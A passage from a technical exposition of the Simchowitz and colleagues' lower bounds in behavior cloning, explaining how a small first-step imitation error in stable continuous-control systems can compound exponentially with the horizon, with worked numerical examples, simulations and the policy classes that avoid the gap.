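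**Later steps reveal nothing more about the target.** Given the first state and action, the rest of a demonstration has the same distribution in every instance:

$$\Pr{}_{g,\xi}\big(x_2,u_2,\dots,x_H,u_H\mid x_1,u_1\big)\ \text{ does not depend on } g \text{ or } \xi .$$

In the car example, the rest of each demonstration is always a row of zeros, so longer demonstrations don't help the learner. Simchowitz and colleagues note that their lower bounds hold even if the demonstrations are much longer than the episodes in which the learned policy acts.

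**The data do not reveal the hidden parameter.** For the same $g$, demonstrations have the same distribution whatever $\xi$ is:

$$\Pr{}_{g,\xi}\big(x_1,u_1,\dots,x_H,u_H\big)=\Pr{}_{g,\xi'}\big(x_1,u_1,\dots,x_H,u_H\big)\quad\text{for all }\xi,\xi' .$$

This follows from the other two properties, since neither the first action nor what comes after it depends on $\xi$. The paper lists it separately because the proof uses it separately. The cars' steering differs only away from the middle of the lane, and no demonstration goes there after the first step.

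### Two reductions

With these properties, the minimax expert risk of the imitation problem equals the regression risk times $\tau$. The proof of this result, the first part of the paper's Proposition 9.1, converts imitation algorithms into regression algorithms and vice versa.

Start with any imitation algorithm. A statistician with only regression data can use it as follows:

1. For each pair $(z_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=g(z_i)$, draw a starting state $x_1$ that matches $z_i$.
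2. Set the first action to $\pi_0(x_1)+\tau y_i v$.
3. Draw the rest of the episode from the distribution that all instances share.
4. Give these artificial demonstrations to the imitation algorithm, which returns a policy $\hat\pi$.
5. Estimate $g(z)$ by averaging over the starting states that match $z$ and over any randomness in the policy's action:

$$\hat g(z)=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\langle v,\ \hat u_1-\pi_0(x_1)\rangle\ \big|\ \mathrm{proj}(x_1)=z\big].$$

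The artificial demonstrations have the same distribution as real ones, so the algorithm performs equally well on both. The last step discards errors in directions other than $v$ and averages the rest, and neither operation can raise a root-mean-square error. So $\tau$ times the regression risk of $\hat g$ is at most the policy's error at the first step, which is at most its expert risk. No imitation algorithm can have a worst-case expert risk below $\tau M_{\text{reg}}(n)$, because it would yield a regression algorithm with a worst-case risk below the minimax risk $M_{\text{reg}}(n)$.

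Now start with a regression algorithm. An imitation learner can use it like this:

1. From each demonstration, keep the input $z=\mathrm{proj}(x_1)$ and the value $y=\langle v,u_1-\pi_0(x_1)\rangle/\tau$, which equals $g(z)$.
2. Run the regression algorithm on these pairs to obtain $\hat g$.
3. Return a policy that plays $\pi_0(x_1)+\tau\hat g(\mathrm{proj}(x_1))\,v$ at the first step and, in the later states that experts visit, the action that every expert takes there.

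This policy makes no errors on the expert's states after the first step. At the first step its error is $\tau$ times that of $\hat g$, so its expert risk is exactly $\tau$ times the regression risk. Together, the two conversions give

$$M_{\text{expert}}(n)=\tau\,M_{\text{reg}}(n).$$

With $s=k=2$, $n=1000$ and $\tau=0.1$, the best possible expert risk is therefore of order 0.0001. It would be the same for 10 steps or for 1,000, because expert risk is a sum over all steps but only the first one contributes. So if the ratio of the two minimax risks grows with the horizon, the growth must come from evaluation risk.

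The equality holds only if every episode begins with the regression task. In the stable systems of the paper's main theorem, only about half do, and the rest start near the origin. The minimax expert risk is then at least $\tau M_{\text{reg}}(n)/2$ and at most $M_{\text{reg}}(n/3)$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially in $n$. That term accounts for the unlikely case that fewer than a third of the demonstrations contain the regression task. For a rate such as $n^{-s/k}$, only the constants change.

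### Proper algorithms are optimal on expert risk

A proper algorithm outputs only policies that could be an expert's. Restricting the learner to proper algorithms does not raise the minimax expert risk here if $\mathcal G$ is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The class of smooth functions is convex because averaging cannot make a derivative exceed the limit.

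Suppose a regression algorithm returns some $\hat g$ outside $\mathcal G$. Replace it with its projection $P\hat g$, the function in $\mathcal G$ closest to it in root-mean-square distance under $D_{\text{reg}}$. For a convex class, a version of Pythagoras' theorem holds for every $g$ in $\mathcal G$:

$$\|\hat g-g\|^2\ \ge\ \|\hat g-P\hat g\|^2+\|P\hat g-g\|^2 .$$

The projection is therefore at least as close to the true function as the original estimate was, whichever function is true. Since $P\hat g$ belongs to $\mathcal G$, the conversion from regression to imitation now gives a policy that plays an expert's first action and the experts' shared actions afterwards. This policy can be completed so that it belongs to the instance class. So

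$$M^{\text{proper}}_{\text{expert}}(n)=M_{\text{expert}}(n),$$

and any class of algorithms that contains all the proper ones has the same value too. Policies with memory, or with elaborate randomness, gain nothing in the expert game. If they do better in the evaluation game, the reason must be how they behave on states the expert does not visit.

The argument depends on both convexity and the L2 loss. For the dyadic class, which is not convex, the best prediction at an unseen input is 0, the average of $1$ and $-1$, but no function in the class takes that value. A proper learner has to guess one of the two, which doubles its mean squared error there from 1 to 2. Simchowitz and colleagues measure expert risk in L2 partly because the argument needs a projection theorem. They also point out that L2 risk is at least as large as the average absolute error, so a low L2 risk is a stronger guarantee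 than a low absolute error, and a gap that persists despite it is a stronger negative result.

### From a first-step error to evaluation risk

It remains to show that an unavoidable error at the first step causes a large evaluation risk. The third part of Proposition 9.1 reduces this to a question about a fixed policy, with no data or learning involved.

Write $\epsilon_n$ for $M_{\text{reg}}(n)$, and let $q(\hat\pi,g)$ be the probability that the policy's first action misses the expert's by at least $\kappa\tau\epsilon_n$ in the direction $v$. Let $R(\hat\pi;g,\xi)$ be the risk one wants to bound, such as evaluation risk. Suppose there is a probability distribution over $\xi$ and a number $K$ such that, for every $g$ and every policy that the algorithms under study may return,

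$$\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[R(\hat\pi;g,\xi)\big]\ \ge\ K\cdot q(\hat\pi,g).$$

This condition means that a first-step error causes a loss of at least $K$, averaged over the hidden parameter, where $K$ may depend on $\epsilon_n$ and the horizon. If the regression problem is typical with constants $\kappa$ and $\delta$, and the algorithm class contains all proper algorithms, then the minimax value of $R$ is at least $K\delta$.

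The proof is a chain of four comparisons. For any algorithm,

$$\sup_{g,\xi}\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[R]\ \ge\ \sup_g\mathbb E_{\xi}\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[R]\ =\ \sup_g\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\,\mathbb E_{\xi}[R]\ \ge\ K\,\sup_g\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[q(\hat\pi,g)\big]\ \ge\ K\delta .$$

- The worst $\xi$ is at least as bad as an average one.
- The demonstrations have the same distribution for every $\xi$. One can therefore draw the data first, let the learner commit to its policy, and draw $\xi$ only afterwards.
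- The condition on $K$ applies to whatever policy the learner has chosen.
- A policy whose first action was usually closer than $\kappa\tau\epsilon_n$ would give a regression estimate that was usually closer than $\kappa\epsilon_n$. Typicality rules this out for at least one $g$.

Exchanging the order of the draws relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If the recordings revealed $\xi$, the learner could choose a different policy for each value of $\xi$, and a bound on the average over $\xi$ for one fixed policy would not help.

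In the car example, an error of $e$ in the first action leaves the car at an offset of $e$ at step 2. Suppose the learned policy then steers by $ax$ at offset $x$. Each step multiplies the offset by $0.9+a$ in the ordinary car and by $0.9-a$ in the reversed one. Suppose also that the learner may only return policies with $|a|\ge0.2$, which includes both experts, whose values are $-0.4$ and $0.4$. In one of the two cars, the offset then grows by at least 10% per step. Let $\xi$ be a fair coin and let the cost of a step be the offset, up to a maximum of 1. The condition holds with

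$$K=\tfrac12\min\big\{1,\ 1.1^{H-2}\,\kappa\tau\epsilon_n\big\}.$$

If $\kappa\tau\epsilon_n=0.0001$, then $K$ is about 0.005 for 50 steps and reaches its maximum of one half at 99 steps, where the minimax evaluation risk is at least $\delta/2$. More demonstrations reduce $\epsilon_n$, but they only delay this point. If $\epsilon_n$ is a thousand times smaller, $K$ reaches one half just 73 steps later.

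To rule out gaps caused only by rare disasters, Simchowitz and colleagues also define an in-probability version of evaluation risk, for costs that are always zero when the expert acts. It is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which some algorithm can keep the probability that the total cost reaches $\epsilon$ at or below a given level on every instance. The proposition covers this version too, since $R$ can be the probability that the cost reaches a threshold. In the car example, the condition holds with $K=\tfrac12$ when the threshold is $\min\{1,1.1^{H-2}\kappa\tau\epsilon_n\}$. Every algorithm therefore has an instance on which the cost reaches the threshold with probability at least $\delta/2$, which does not fall as $n$ or $H$ grows.

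The example's weak point is its requirement that $|a|\ge0.2$. Without it, the learner can again avoid the instability by never steering ($a=0$), and no constant $K$ of this kind exists. A convincing lower bound has to replace this arbitrary restriction with demonstrations that give the learner a reason to steer.

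## The exponential gap in stable systems, 2025

Simchowitz and colleagues add demonstrations in which the expert has to act. When the learner copies those actions, it cancels a force that would otherwise keep the system stable. The learner then has to stabilize the system itself, and the right way to do so depends on a fact it cannot learn from the demonstrations.

### The theorem and its constants

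Fix a dimension $k$ and a smoothness $s\ge2$, and write $\epsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$ for the regression rate. Theorem 1 concerns an instance class in which states and actions each have $k+2$ coordinates. All experts and dynamics are deterministic, with bounded slope and curvature. All the dynamics are exponentially incrementally stable, both alone and with their own expert, and the constants $C$ and $\rho$ are the same for the whole class. For one fixed cost function and all $n\ge1$ and $H\ge2$, Simchowitz and colleagues prove two statements:

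- Some proper algorithm has an expected expert risk of at most $C_1\epsilon_n$ on every instance.
- Every algorithm that returns simple policies has an instance on which

$$\mathbb E\big[R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ C_2\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ \frac1{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

$L$ bounds the slope of the policy's mean action, or how much the action can change per unit change in state. $M$ bounds the mean action's curvature, or how fast that slope can change. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $k$ and $s$.

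Set all constants to 1 for illustration, and suppose $\epsilon_n=0.001$. The lower bound on evaluation risk is then 0.011 for 50 steps and 0.13 for 100, and it reaches its cap after 142. Expert risk stays at 0.001 throughout. The growth is exponential only up to the cap, so the theorem never proves a ratio of the two risks greater than about $1/(ML^2\epsilon_n)$. (Simchowitz and colleagues' slides state the result informally with $2^H$, but the base they prove for stable systems is 1.05.)

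An expected cost can be large because of a few disasters. Theorem 2 rules this out for the same class and the same cost function, under which experts never pay anything. For every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is an instance on which

$$\Pr\Big[\text{total cost}\ \ge\ C_3\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \frac1{ML^2}\Big\}\Big]\ \ge\ C_4 .$$

The probability $C_4$ depends on $k$ and $s$ but does not shrink as $n$ or $H$ grows.

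Both theorems follow from the more detailed Theorem 1.A, which starts from any convex, typical regression problem with bounded slope and curvature. It states the result in terms of minimax risks:

$$\frac\tau2\,M_{\text{reg}}(n)\ \le\ M_{\text{expert}}(n)\ \le\ M_{\text{reg}}(n/3)+Ce^{-cn},$$

$$M^{\mathbb A}_{\text{eval,prob}}(n,c\delta)\ \ge\ c\,\min\Big\{\kappa\Big(\frac{17}{16}\Big)^{H-2}M_{\text{reg}}(n),\ \frac1{L^2M(k+2)}\Big\}.$$

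Here $\mathbb A$ is the class of algorithms that return simple policies, and $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are the typicality constants. The left side of the second line is the in-probability evaluation risk at level $c\delta$.

Expert risk has two bounds because only about half of the episodes begin with the regression task. Out of $n=1000$ demonstrations, usually between 470 and 530 contain it. For the lower bound, the proof assumes that the learner gets 1,000 regression examples, which can only help it. The upper bound assumes that at least a third of the demonstrations contain the task, and the chance of having fewer is below $10^{-24}$.

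The lower bound also has a factor of $\tfrac12$, because half of the new episodes contain no regression error. This factor is conservative, since a root-mean-square error would fall only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The upper bound drops $\tau$, which is less than 1. If the regression risk is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, the two main terms differ by a factor of about $3.5/\tau$ for every $n$ and $H$. The growth with the horizon therefore comes entirely from evaluation risk.

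### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The core of the construction is a pair of linear systems with two coordinates. Each obeys $x_{h+1}=A_ix_h+u_h$, and its expert plays $u=K_ix$. A parameter $\mu$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ sets the strength of the effect. For $\mu=\tfrac12$ the matrices are

$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0.75\\-0.75&0\end{bmatrix},\quad K_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1.5&-0.75\\0.75&0\end{bmatrix},$$

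$$A_2=\begin{bmatrix}-0.875&0.75\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.875&-0.75\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

A linear system is stable when all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The characteristic polynomial of $A_1$ is $\lambda^2-1.5\lambda+0.5625=(\lambda-0.75)^2$, so both of its eigenvalues are 0.75. The eigenvalues of $A_2$ are $-0.875$ and 0, so both systems are stable. With its own expert, each system has the matrix $A_i+K_i=0$, so the expert brings any state to the origin in one step.

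Suppose now that the demonstrations only contain states of the form $(0,y)$. Both experts then play $(-0.75y,0)$, and both systems move to the origin, because the first columns of the matrices are multiplied by zero and the second columns of $A_1$ and $A_2$ agree, as do those of $K_1$ and $K_2$. The learner therefore cannot tell from any number of these demonstrations which system is the true one.

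A linear policy that agrees with the demonstrations must have the same second column as the experts, while its first column is free:

$$\hat K=\begin{bmatrix}a&-0.75\\b&0\end{bmatrix},\quad
A_1+\hat K=\begin{bmatrix}1.5+a&0\\b-0.75&0\end{bmatrix},\quad
A_2+\hat K=\begin{bmatrix}a-0.875&0\\b&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The zeros at the top right mean that the second coordinate no longer affects the first. Each step multiplies the first coordinate by $1.5+a$ in system 1 and by $a-0.875$ in system 2. Stability requires $a$ to lie between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ in system 1 and between $-0.125$ and $1.875$ in system 2, and these ranges do not overlap.

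| Learner's response $a$ | Growth per step in system 1 | Growth per step in system 2 | Steps for an error of 0.001 to reach 1 in the worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1.5$, copied from expert 1 | 0 | 2.375 | 8 |
| $-0.3125$, the best hedge | 1.1875 | 1.1875 | 41 |
| 0, no response | 1.5 | 0.875 | 18 |
| 0.875, copied from expert 2 | 2.375 | 0 | 8 |

The best hedge is halfway between $-1.5$ and $0.875$, and even there the error grows by 18.75% per step in both systems. For general $\mu$ the smallest possible growth factor is $1+\tfrac38\mu$. Simchowitz and colleagues use the simpler bound $1+\tfrac14\mu$, which gives 1.125 here. Their theorem uses $\mu=\tfrac14$, for which the simpler bound is $17/16$ and the exact minimum is 1.094. (Some constants in the proof match $\mu=\tfrac12$ instead, where the margin is larger.)

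System 1 is stable when left alone, but imitating a good expert can destabilize it because its stability depends on the coupling between its coordinates. An offset of 1 in the first coordinate would grow by half at each step, but it also pushes the second coordinate below zero, which pulls the first one back. Without any input, the offset rises to about 1.7 and is below its starting value after eight steps. The expert cancels this pull and replaces it with a direct correction of $-1.5$ times the offset. The demonstrations show only the cancellation, so a learner that copies it removes the pull without any evidence that a correction must replace it.

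No linear policy can match the expert's visible actions and also stabilize both systems. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, so the difficulty comes from having to match the expert as well. Control theorists have long studied a different problem, in which two systems need different controllers, with the gap metric of Zames and El-Sakkary (1981), which measures how far one controller can stabilize both.

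### How the regression task supplies the error

A learner could copy these linear experts exactly and never leave the demonstrated states, as with the two cars. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore combine the pair with the regression task from the previous section.

The first two coordinates of the state are for the pair, and the other $k$ hold the regression input $z$. Half of the episodes start far from the origin, at a point that encodes $z$. The expert plays $\tau g(z)$ in the first coordinate, and the dynamics subtract the same amount, so the system lands on the origin and stays there. If the learner's action differs from the expert's by $e$, the system lands about $e$ away from the origin along the first coordinate, in a state that no expert visits.

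The other half of the episodes start close to the origin with a first coordinate of zero, and contain the action the learner has to copy. Bump functions join the two regions so that neither the dynamics nor the expert's policy changes abruptly. The nonlinear terms are small enough for the stable linear part to dominate everywhere.

The argument so far does not rule out a policy with a small constant push that happens to cancel the offset $e$. The dynamics therefore have a second hidden parameter, a sign $\omega$, which changes the offset after the first step to $(1-\omega\tau)e$. With $e=0.01$ and $\tau=0.1$, the system lands at 0.009 or 0.011, depending on $\omega$. The proof follows the same policy from both points. A constant push shifts both runs equally and leaves their difference of 0.002 unchanged. In one of the two systems this difference then grows by at least a sixteenth per step,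 so the two runs cannot both stay near the origin.

The same comparison explains why the noise in a simple policy does not help. The noise has the same distribution in every state, so both runs can use the same random numbers, and the noise cancels in the difference between them. For curved policies, the proof relies on a smooth function being almost linear near a point. It adapts an argument by Jin and colleagues (2017) on how quickly gradient descent leaves a saddle point.

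The cap also comes from smoothness. A strongly curved policy could match the experts' actions at the starting states and still have a different slope at the origin. The construction counters this by placing those states within a distance $\Delta$ of order $1/(LM\sqrt{k+2})$. A policy whose slope differs enough to restore stability then avoids the exponential growth, but it must miss the experts' actions by order $M\Delta^2$, which is $1/(L^2M(k+2))$. The starting states therefore depend on $L$ and $M$, although the theorem is worded as if one class of problems worked for all values.

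*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves a bound that is compatible with the theorem, although the two seem to conflict. If the expert satisfies a related stability condition, evaluation risk is at most of order $H$ times the summed prediction error. The bound also requires the learner's action distribution to change in total variation by at most a constant multiple of the change in state. A deterministic policy that reacts to the state cannot meet this requirement, because any two different actions have a total variation distance of 1. Adding Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ makes the constant about $L/\sigma$, but also adds about $\sigma$ to the prediction error at every step. The bound is then of order $LH^2$, which exceeds the maximum cost $H$ unless the policy hardly reacts to the state.

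### What the learner may know without escaping

The lower bound restricts the policy that the learner returns, not how the learner finds it. It covers behavior cloning, the offline discriminator games and inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the learner does not interact with the system. It also covers offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings to find a policy with low cost and does not have to imitate anyone.

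Knowing the cost function does not help the learner, because it is the same in every instance. It penalizes any offset in the first coordinate and, near the origin, any action that differs from that of either expert. It is zero on every demonstration, so a learner that also receives recorded costs sees only zeros. The learner can tell from the cost function that leaving the visible states would be bad, but not how to return to them.

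Even infinitely long demonstrations don't help, because their later steps look the same in every instance. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove the bound when the total cost is the largest single-step cost instead of the sum, so the growth does not come from adding up more steps.

Reinforcement learning theorists often explain failures of offline learning by poor coverage: the data omit states that a good policy would visit. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* points out that the usual measures of coverage take their best possible value here, since the expert produced the data. These measures compare how often states occur, without accounting for how close an unvisited state is to a visited one. The learner is only 0.001 away from the visited states, but the data contain no information about the states it reaches.

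The systems are also easy to control for anyone who knows their dynamics, because a single action of moderate size can move them from any state to any other. The learner knows one policy, doing nothing, whose Q-function has a slope that does not grow with the horizon.

### The cost in demonstrations

More data reduces $\epsilon_n$ and therefore delays the growth. To offset a factor of $1.05^H$ when the error falls like $n^{-s/k}$, the learner needs

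$$\big(1.05^{H}\big)^{k/s}$$

times as many demonstrations. Take $k=4$ and $s=2$, so that halving the expert risk takes four times as much data. For $H=100$ the growth factor is about 131, and its square is about 17,000. A learner that would have needed 1,000 demonstrations for a single step now needs 17 million.

| $k$ | $s$ | Regression rate | $H=50$ | $H=100$ | $H=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
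| 4 | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 130 | 17,000 | 300 million |
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-1}$ | 11 | 130 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 20 | $n^{-10}$ | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The last three columns show the factor by which the number of demonstrations must grow. The ratio of the two risks is the same in every row, but the amount of extra data needed to offset it varies widely. When the expert is very smooth and the regression input has few dimensions, the error falls so quickly with more data that 63% more demonstrations make up for 100 steps. In the first row, doubling the data makes up for only seven more steps. These figures come from a lower bound, so they show the least extra data a learner needs, up to constants, and that amount may not be enough.

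In finite problems with discrete actions, the ratio of the two minimax risks is of order $H$. If we ignore constants, $1.05^H$ is smaller than $H$ up to about 92 steps and similar in size at 100. At 200 steps, however, the ratio is 200 for discrete actions and about 17,000 for continuous ones. For short episodes, the difference between linear and exponential growth matters less than the constants, which the theorem does not determine.

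### The simulations

Simchowitz and colleagues also used their construction to benchmark common training methods. They chose four coordinates and $\mu=\tfrac18$, a milder instability that let them show longer episodes. The true system was always system 1, and $g$ was a small neural network with random weights. Behavior cloning trained a similar network on 8,192 demonstrations for 10,000 iterations, minimizing squared error.

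They tested every method from 80 starting states, 16 for each of five training runs, in episodes of 2 to 32 steps. The rollout cost was the largest magnitude the first coordinate reached during an episode, which is always zero for the expert. They report these costs only as curves, which show how the methods rank and the shape of the growth but don't give exact values.

Behavior cloning did worst, and its error compounded strongly as episodes got longer. Diffusion policies did better, and executing several predicted actions in a row helped further.

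Random actions had a lower rollout cost than all the learned policies. They were drawn at each step from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\tfrac16$, regardless of the state. They caused larger errors than the learned policies at first, but these errors did not accumulate, because the system is stable when the actions do not depend on its state. Doing nothing had the same advantage. The rollout cost favors both somewhat, because unlike the theorem's cost, it does not directly penalize failing to copy the expert.

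During a behavior cloning run, the validation loss kept falling while the cost of 32-step rollouts rose. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have selected a policy that drove badly.

The pair of systems explains how this can happen. Suppose the learner has so far learned a fraction $q$ of the expert's visible response and does not react to the first coordinate at all. The larger eigenvalue of system 1 is then

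$$1-\frac\mu2+\frac{3\mu}2\sqrt q .$$

It exceeds 1 as soon as $q$ is greater than $\tfrac19$, whatever the value of $\mu$. For $\mu=\tfrac18$ it is 0.94 at the start of training, 1.07 when the learner has learned half of the response, and 1.125 when it has learned all of it. Each improvement in fit removes more of the natural brake. (A real network may also pick up some response to the first coordinate by accident, which this calculation leaves out.)

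The calculation also shows a limit of the experiment. With a growth factor of 1.125, an error becomes about 34 times larger in the 30 steps after the regression step. Under the best hedge for $\mu=\tfrac18$, it grows by only 4.7% per step, or about fourfold in total. The theorem guarantees only this fourfold growth, and only in the worse of the two systems. In system 2, a learner that ignores the first coordinate would be stable. The team tested only system 1, where this natural default fails. That is a fair way to show that the failure occurs, but it does not measure how the methods do on average over the two systems.

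### How far the construction speaks to ordinary tasks

The stability assumption is realistic for many robots. In end-effector control, a built-in controller moves the robot's hand to the position the policy requests. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* argues that this controller makes the robot's response to requested positions incrementally stable. The paper also reports exponential growth in a simulation with other synthetic dynamics that are stable everywhere.

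The demonstrations are much less typical, because their first coordinate has to be exactly zero near the origin. If one recorded state were $(0.0001,0)$, expert 1 would respond with $-0.00015$ in the first coordinate and expert 2 with $+0.0000875$. With exact recordings, the learner could identify the system from this state alone. Human and machine demonstrators both vary slightly, so most real recordings contain some deviations of this kind. These deviations help only if they are larger than the recording error, and a very consistent expert may provide few of them. Another theorem in the paper shows that behavior cloning avoids the exponential gap when the expert's states are sufficiently spread out.

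System 2 is also unusual in that an offset in its first coordinate, if left alone, changes sign at every step. A passive mechanical system observed at short intervals does not do this, but a digital controller that overcorrects can. An engineer who could rule out such behavior would know that the true system is system 1 and could choose $a$ accordingly. The theorem does not establish whether a pair of systems without this feature would work equally well. The general mechanism needs only two plausible systems that require incompatible corrections in a direction the data do not cover.

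The guaranteed failure is also modest. After 20 steps, $1.05^H$ is only 2.7. For $k=s=2$, the rough count in the previous section gave a 1% chance of a large regression error, and the proof loses another factor of eight in turning this error into a large cost, which leaves a guaranteed failure probability of about 0.1%. This probability never falls with more data, which is the theoretical point, but an engineer would hardly notice it among other causes of failure. The learned policies in the simulations did far worse than this guarantee, so the proof's constants probably understate how much the construction harms real training methods.

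Results on standard benchmarks are more reassuring. Foster and colleagues found no effect of the horizon in their Walker2d experiment, although its actions are continuous. This is consistent with a worst-case theorem, which allows for easy instances, but it shows that continuous actions and a smooth learner do not by themselves produce exponential growth.

Validation loss can also be misleading on ordinary robots, for simpler reasons. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) studies robots whose built-in controller pulls them towards the requested position and damps their motion. The controller's stiffness and damping determine how strongly it amplifies the policy's errors. Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on this amplification multiplied by the validation loss, so the controller setting with the lowest loss is not necessarily the safest. The analysis assumes that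 errors at different steps are independent, so it excludes the feedback that causes the exponential gap, in which a policy's mistakes lead to further mistakes.

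## Which policies escape the exponential gap, 2025 to 2026

The exponential lower bound applies only to simple policies, which have no memory, a smooth mean action and noise whose distribution does not depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of these restrictions is enough to avoid exponential growth in their construction. They explain why with a system that has a single coordinate:

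$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,\qquad x_1=\epsilon .$$

The learner knows the growth factor $\rho>1$ but not the sign $\xi$, which is 1 or $-1$. The starting offset $\epsilon$ represents the learner's first-step error, and the learner aims to keep the offset small. Near zero, a smooth deterministic policy is roughly $u=kx$ plus a constant. An offset is then multiplied at each step by $|\rho+k|$ for one sign and $|\rho-k|$ for the other, and the larger factor is at least $\rho$. With $\rho=1.5$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the offset exceeds 1 after 18 steps even with the best choice, $k=0$.

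### Three ways to handle an unknown sign

A policy with a clock can alternate between the two corrections, playing $-\rho x$ at odd steps and $\rho x$ at even steps. If $\xi=1$, the first action cancels the offset. If $\xi=-1$, the first action turns the offset into $-2\rho\epsilon$ and the second cancels it. Either way, the state is zero by step 3 and stays there, and in the example the offset never exceeds 0.003. A policy with memory can also cancel the offset without a clock. From step 2, it can compute $(x_2-u_1)/x_1=\xi\rho$ and play the exact correction, even if the learner does not know $\rho$.

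A policy with neither clock nor memory can toss a coin at every step and play $\rho x$ or $-\rho x$ with equal probability. Simchowitz and colleagues call this "benevolent gambler's ruin", after the gambler who keeps staking everything on double or nothing and eventually loses it all. Here the thing lost is the offset. Each toss either cancels it or multiplies it by $2\rho$, so after $t$ tosses it has size $(2\rho)^t\epsilon$ with probability $2^{-t}$ and is otherwise zero. Its expected size is $\rho^t\epsilon$, which still grows exponentially. But the cost of a step cannot exceed 1, so the expected cost is

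$$2^{-t}\min\{1,(2\rho)^t\epsilon\}.$$

This rises by a factor of $\rho$ per step until $(2\rho)^t\epsilon$ reaches 1, and then halves at every step. The turning point is $t=\log(1/\epsilon)/\log(2\rho)$, where the expected cost is

$$2^{-t}=\epsilon^{\,p},\qquad p=\frac{\log 2}{\log(2\rho)} .$$

For $\rho=1.5$, $p$ is about 0.63. When $\epsilon=0.001$, the expected cost of a step never exceeds 0.013, and the expected total cost stays below 0.05 however long the episode is. The drawback is that better predictions now lower this limit more slowly, since a thousandfold smaller $\epsilon$ lowers it only about 78-fold.

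The third policy is deterministic and memoryless but not smooth. It divides the distances from zero into bands and plays $\rho x$ and $-\rho x$ in alternate bands. Each band's outer edge is $(2\rho)^2$ times as far from zero as its inner edge. A wrong action multiplies the offset by $2\rho$, so after at most two wrong actions the state is in the next band, where the policy plays the opposite sign and cancels the offset. For $\rho=1.5$ the offset never exceeds nine times its starting value.

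The bands get narrower towards zero, and the action jumps at every edge. A version with the jumps smoothed out would still be consistent with the theorem. Its action, of size $\rho|x|$, would have to change sign over a distance proportional to $|x|$, which requires a curvature of order $1/|x|$. To work at offsets as small as $\epsilon_n$, the policy needs a curvature limit $M$ of order $1/\epsilon_n$. The theorem's cap, $1/(ML^2)$, is then also of order $\epsilon_n$, so the theorem no longer implies a gap.

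These ideas all work on the pair of stable systems from the main theorem too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that policies that repeat a cycle of three rules, or commit to three actions at a time, reduce evaluation risk to the order of the regression error from $n/3$ samples, plus an exponentially small term. The banded policy does the same, while the random policy achieves a smaller power of that error. But these policies are designed for a learner who knows that only two systems are possible and what correction each one needs. They show which restrictions the proof depends on, but they are not a general method for controlling a robot with more uncertain dynamics.

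They also don't explain why diffusion policies did better than plain behavior cloning in the original simulations. The random rule needs two distinct actions in the same state, but *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* notes that trained diffusion policies rarely show several distinct modes.

### A weaker bound for random policies

Randomizing does not remove the gap completely. Simchowitz and colleagues' Theorem 3 uses the same systems as the main theorem but allows the noise to depend on the state. The mean action must still be smooth, and the noise must be anti-concentrated. This means that for any two states, there must be a way to pair the policy's random actions so that their difference, measured in any direction, is at least $\alpha$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at least $\beta$. Deterministic policies, Gaussian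 noise and the coin toss all meet this condition. It excludes policies whose mean is smooth only because of very rare, very large actions.

For large enough $n$, every algorithm that returns such policies has an instance on which

$$\Big(\mathbb E\big[(\text{total cost})^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\ \ge\ C\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \epsilon_n^{\,1-\frac{1}{C'(1+\log(1/(\alpha\beta)))}}\Big\}.$$

Here the cap on the growth falls as $n$ grows, whereas for simple policies it did not depend on $n$. It falls more slowly than $\epsilon_n$, just as $\epsilon^{0.63}$ falls more slowly than $\epsilon$.

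Two features weaken this result. First, it measures the root-mean-square cost, which gives extra weight to rare large failures. In the coin-toss example with $\epsilon=0.001$, the average cost of a step peaks at 0.011, while its root-mean-square peaks at 0.09. Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that a sharper proof would cover the ordinary average. Second, the constant $C'$ is unspecified. If it were 10, then for $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac14$ the cap would be about $\epsilon_n^{0.97}$, which is 0.0012 when $\epsilon_n=0.001$. The theorem therefore establishes a worse rate, but not necessarily a large loss at realistic sample sizes.

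### Unstable dynamics

If the dynamics may be unstable when left alone, no policy escapes. Theorem 4 keeps the expert's side of the problem as easy as possible, since each expert corrects any deviation in a single step, and some proper algorithm still has an expert risk of order $\epsilon_n$. Yet for every algorithm, including those whose policies remember, randomize or jump, there is an instance with

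$$\mathbb E\big[R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ C_2\min\{2^H\epsilon_n,\,1\}\qquad\text{for}\quad 2\le H\le\tfrac12e^{d/8},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the state. Episodes of 100 steps require 43 dimensions and episodes of 1,000 steps require 61.

One dimension is not enough because an unknown sign is too easy to guess. The proof replaces it with an unknown rotation or reflection $O_t$, drawn afresh at every step:

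$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,O_tx_t+u_t .$$

The expert would play $-\rho O_tx_t$, but its own state is always zero after the first step, so the demonstrations reveal nothing about $O_t$. To cancel an offset, the learner has to push against $O_tx_t$, whose direction is uniformly random given everything the learner has seen. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and a perpendicular push only lengthens the state. If $\theta$ is the angle between $O_tx_t$ and $u_t$, then

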